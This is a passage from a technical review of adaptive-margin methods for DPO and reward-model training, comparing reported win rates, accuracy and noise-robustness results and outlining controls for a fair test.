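| Ordinary | 62.8% ± 0.2 | – | 7.7% ± 1.0 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 61.5% ± 0.4 | 53.1% ± 1.1 | 8.4% ± 0.8 |
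| Known margins | 61.3% ± 0.3 | 56.9% ± 1.5 | 10.4% ± 1.1 |
| Known margins used as weights | 64.0% ± 0.1 | 50.7% ± 1.8 | 8.1% ± 0.6 |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 63.0% ± 0.1 | 62.2% ± 1.8 | 11.1% ± 1.2 |

Weighting, the most accurate method, again had the lowest win rate of the margin and weight variants. Compared preferences beat known margins by five points with UltraRM as the judge, but the two were not clearly different on AlpacaEval 2. Both scored higher than ordinary DPO there, which is the best evidence in these experiments that margins can help a policy under a judge that was not trained on UltraFeedback.

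It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from knowing each pair's preference strength. Known margins also did better than a fixed margin of 1, but that comparison is fair only if the known margins average about 1. If their average is larger, they push the policy further, and a larger fixed margin might have done just as well.

No person judged a response or compared two preferences in any of these runs, and UltraFeedback's single score per response can't represent opposite views.

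### Better strength labels or more training

The new method used two comparisons per preference pair, so it made twice as many updates to the policy as the other methods did in their single pass through the data. To check whether the extra updates explained its lead, Chittepu and colleagues trained the other methods for two passes.

| DPO training | Win rate, one pass | Win rate, two passes | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, two passes |
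|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 54.9% | 57.6% | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| Known margins | 61.3% | 56.1% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Known margins used as weights | 53.7% | 59.5% | 72.1% | 70.0% |

None of them reached the 62.4% of random sampling, so the researchers conclude that the improvement came from the method and not the extra training. This check is useful but incomplete, because they do not report how often ordinary DPO with two passes beats ordinary DPO with one, which would show what extra training achieves without any margin. A second pass lowered accuracy for every method but raised the win rate for two of the three, so accuracy was again a misleading measure of the policy.

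Their experiment with a smaller data set casts more doubt on the conclusion. They took 7,500 preference pairs and varied the number of comparisons per pair. They trained the other methods on the same pairs, and the policy trained with known margins beat the one trained with ordinary DPO 60% of the time.

| Comparisons per pair | Win rate, random sampling | Accuracy, random sampling | Win rate, iterative sampling | Accuracy, iterative sampling |
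|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| 2 | 71% | 66% | 68% | 67% |
| 4 | 77% | 66% | 77% | 65% |
| 8 | 77% | 65% | 75% | 64% |
| 16 | 72% | 66% | 69% | 63% |

With one comparison per pair, the new method makes about as many updates as the others, and both of its versions do slightly worse than known margins. The 17-point lead that the paper highlights for small data sets appears at four or eight comparisons per pair, after four or eight times as many updates. With batches of 64 examples, one pass through 7,500 pairs is about 117 updates, so the other policies may have been far from fully trained. The two-pass check does not cover this case, because it used the full data set, where a single pass takes about 940 updates.

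The noise tests offer another way to find out what the strength labels contribute. In the one described earlier, the chance of a correct label is:

P(correct label) = σ(difference in strength / temperature)

If one response is better than the other by 2 points, the label is correct 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 53% of the time at a temperature of 16, which is barely better than chance.

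| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 4 | Temperature 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, iterative sampling | 80.6% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, random sampling | 67.2% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Win rate, iterative sampling | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Win rate, random sampling | 56% | 56% | 59% |

Chittepu and colleagues read this as robustness to labelling errors. But if a method works as well with nearly random strength labels as with better ones, its success may not depend on the labels. With almost meaningless labels, random sampling's win rate was only about three points below the 62.4% it reached in the main experiment. These results have no intervals, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

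A second noise test gave somewhat conflicting evidence. When the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the strength labels, the win rates fell for both versions, so the labels probably do contribute something to the policy.

The accuracy of iterative sampling, however, rose slightly with the share of flipped labels. This may be because wrong labels change how often each preference is trained on as the stronger one. With correct labels, every preference is labeled the stronger one twice. If half the labels are wrong and partners are drawn evenly from the weaker preferences, a preference stronger than 10% of the others is labeled the stronger one about 3.3 times, and one stronger than 90% about 1.1 times. Wrong labels therefore give weak preferences more training, which can raise accuracy when every preference counts equally.

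### Policies trained with the act-adaptive margin

Fang and colleagues used their role-play reward models to supply the preferences for DPO. They used 6,864 dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English, each with replies from six language models. They trained the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and tested the policies on two role-play benchmarks, CharacterEval and their own RolePlayEval. Higher scores are better, and the paired RolePlayEval figures are for Chinese and English.

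| Source of the rewards | CharacterEval, 7B | RolePlayEval, 7B | CharacterEval, 32B | RolePlayEval, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 3.25 | 3.87 / 3.83 | 3.31 | 3.95 / 3.90 |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.26 | 3.76 / 3.73 | 3.51 | 3.98 / 4.04 |
| Act-adaptive margin | 3.58 | 3.87 / 3.86 | 3.73 | 4.05 / 4.08 |
| The same, plus self-training | 3.58 | 3.91 / 3.91 | 3.75 | 4.07 / 4.10 |

Training with the act-adaptive reward model produced a better policy than training with the Bradley-Terry one in every column. On RolePlayEval, though, the 7B act-adaptive policy only matched the untuned model, while the Bradley-Terry policy was worse than the untuned model. Self-training added little on either benchmark.

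An advantage of these results over the DPO margins above is that the scale of the rewards can't explain the gain, because DPO uses only the reward model's ranking of the two responses. The exception would be if the researchers used the size of the gap between rewards to choose pairs. Better ranking probably can explain the gain, since the Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than chance on unfamiliar characters. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of a working reward model than for the value of a margin.

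The policy results also don't separate the margin from the extra fine-tuning term, because the Bradley-Terry reward model had neither.

The CharacterEval scores may also reflect imitation of Doubao, ByteDance's role-play model, which was one of the six models that wrote the training replies. On the benchmark's three dimensions (attractiveness, conversation and knowledge), the Doubao model tested scores 3.62, 3.81 and 3.36, and the fully trained 7B policy scores 3.61, 3.79 and 3.35. The match may be a coincidence, and the 32B policy scores higher than Doubao. But if the reward model often ranked Doubao's replies first, DPO may have taught the 7B policy to imitate them. Training a policy with Doubao's reply always marked as the winner would test this, similar to how DeltaQwen always preferred the larger model's response.

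Five people also compared the 32B policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Doubao on 200 dialogues and preferred the 32B policy overall. They did not compare it with the policy trained on Bradley-Terry rewards, so their judgements support the whole training recipe but not the margin in particular.

In the 2026 version, Fang and colleagues train policies with GRPO and report state-of-the-art results on two role-play benchmarks, CharacterEval and Charm. Because GRPO normalises rewards, uniformly larger rewards would give no benefit. The state-of-the-art results compare the policies with other systems, so attributing the results to the margin requires a matched run with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

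Li and colleagues also report a better policy with APLOT than with Bradley-Terry. Checking the reward scale matters even more for APLOT, because its two variants produce margins of very different sizes when computed from the formulas as written.

### Adaptive margins inside DPO

Other researchers put adaptive margins into DPO or its relatives, and they too disagree about which pairs should get the larger margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) introduces γ-PO, which prioritizes pairs with large reward gaps and reduces the influence of ambiguous ones. The paper reports an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

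*AMaPO* takes the opposite approach. It argues that existing margins waste training on pairs the policy already ranks correctly and correct misranked pairs too weakly. It bases each pair's margin on how many standard deviations the pair is from the average, then uses an exponential function to exaggerate the differences. This pushes the policy harder on misranked pairs, including mislabelled ones, and less on the rest.

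Rho's Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO) also favours hard pairs, but does so by weighting the loss. It trains a reward model to estimate each pair's gap, then uses the estimate to set the pair's weight. On a task of writing text with a given sentiment, Rho reports gains over the next-best method of up to 33.3% with high-quality data and 10.5% with low-quality data. Sentiment is close to a single scale, so the task is a poor test of what happens when people want different things.

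Each of these methods changes how far the policy moves as well as which pairs move it. Chittepu and colleagues describe β-DPO, which leaves the margin unchanged and adjusts β for each batch according to data quality. Its rationale is that the best β depends on how informative the pairs are. If so, a margin method may beat DPO at one standard β only because the margin produces a better effective β for that data set.

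In HelpSteer2-Preference's DPO comparison, which used strength ratings from people, the three losses produced nearly equal policies. This result does not rule out a small benefit from a margin, but it suggests that the larger gains on UltraFeedback may not carry over to human ratings.

### What a fair test would include

A developer can start with best-of-n sampling, which takes little compute. The developer trains one reward model with the margin and one without, then uses each to pick the highest-scoring of the same 16 responses to every prompt. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which response is picked. With either model, the KL divergence from the starting policy is also at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 responses. If people don't prefer the responses picked using the reward model with the margin, the margin offers little except larger gaps between rewards.

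A full test then trains policies with each method, using the same preference pairs and number of updates. The ordinary loss needs its own search for the best β, since a value that works well with the margin may limit the policy trained without it. Plotting each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the reference model at several points during training also helps. If the two methods' curves coincide, the margin only moved the policy further from the reference model, without raising its win rate at a given divergence.

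Two controls test whether the adaptive margins carry useful information about individual pairs. The first gives every pair the average of the adaptive margins. The second shuffles the margins among the pairs, which keeps the same set of margin sizes but breaks their connection to the pairs. If the policy trained with shuffled margins does equally well, measuring preference strength was unnecessary.

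The two studies with the most detailed policy results each had some of these controls.

| Control | Chittepu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference data | Yes, with added strength labels | Yes, before self-training |
| Same amount of training | Not in the main test, but baselines also ran for two passes | Two passes for each policy |
| β tuned for the ordinary loss | No, 0.1 for every method | Not in the main text |
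| Fixed margin | Yes, a margin of 1 | No |
| Shuffled margins | Partly, through noisy strength labels | No |
| Comparison at equal KL | No, though they plot KL during training | No |
| Several training runs | Six for the 3B model | None reported |
| Human judges | No | Yes, but not against the Bradley-Terry policy |
| Results split by how far people agree | No, only by score difference | No |

The test also has to be large enough. Detecting a true win rate of 53% with 80% power takes about 2,200 independent comparisons. With only 200 prompts, the measured win rate is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Each method also needs several training runs, because two policies trained with the same method but different random seeds can differ by a point or more.

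Splitting the results by how much people agree on each prompt would show whether a method helps with ambiguous pairs. Before training, several people would compare two of the starting policy's responses to each test prompt, and the developer would sort the prompts into agreed, near-tie and diverging groups. Because the groups are based on the starting policy's responses, they don't depend on the final comparison. In the agreed group, a better policy should win more often. In the near-tie group, little should change, and a policy that has changed a lot from the starting policy there has probably learned noise.

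A win rate is not very informative for the diverging group, because two very different policies can each win half the time. A better measure is how often each policy takes each side, such as complying or refusing, compared with how people split. If the ordinary policy complies with a type of request 70% of the time and the policy trained with a margin complies 99% of the time, the margin has made the policy take one side almost every time on a question where people disagree, even if the win rate between the two policies is 50%.
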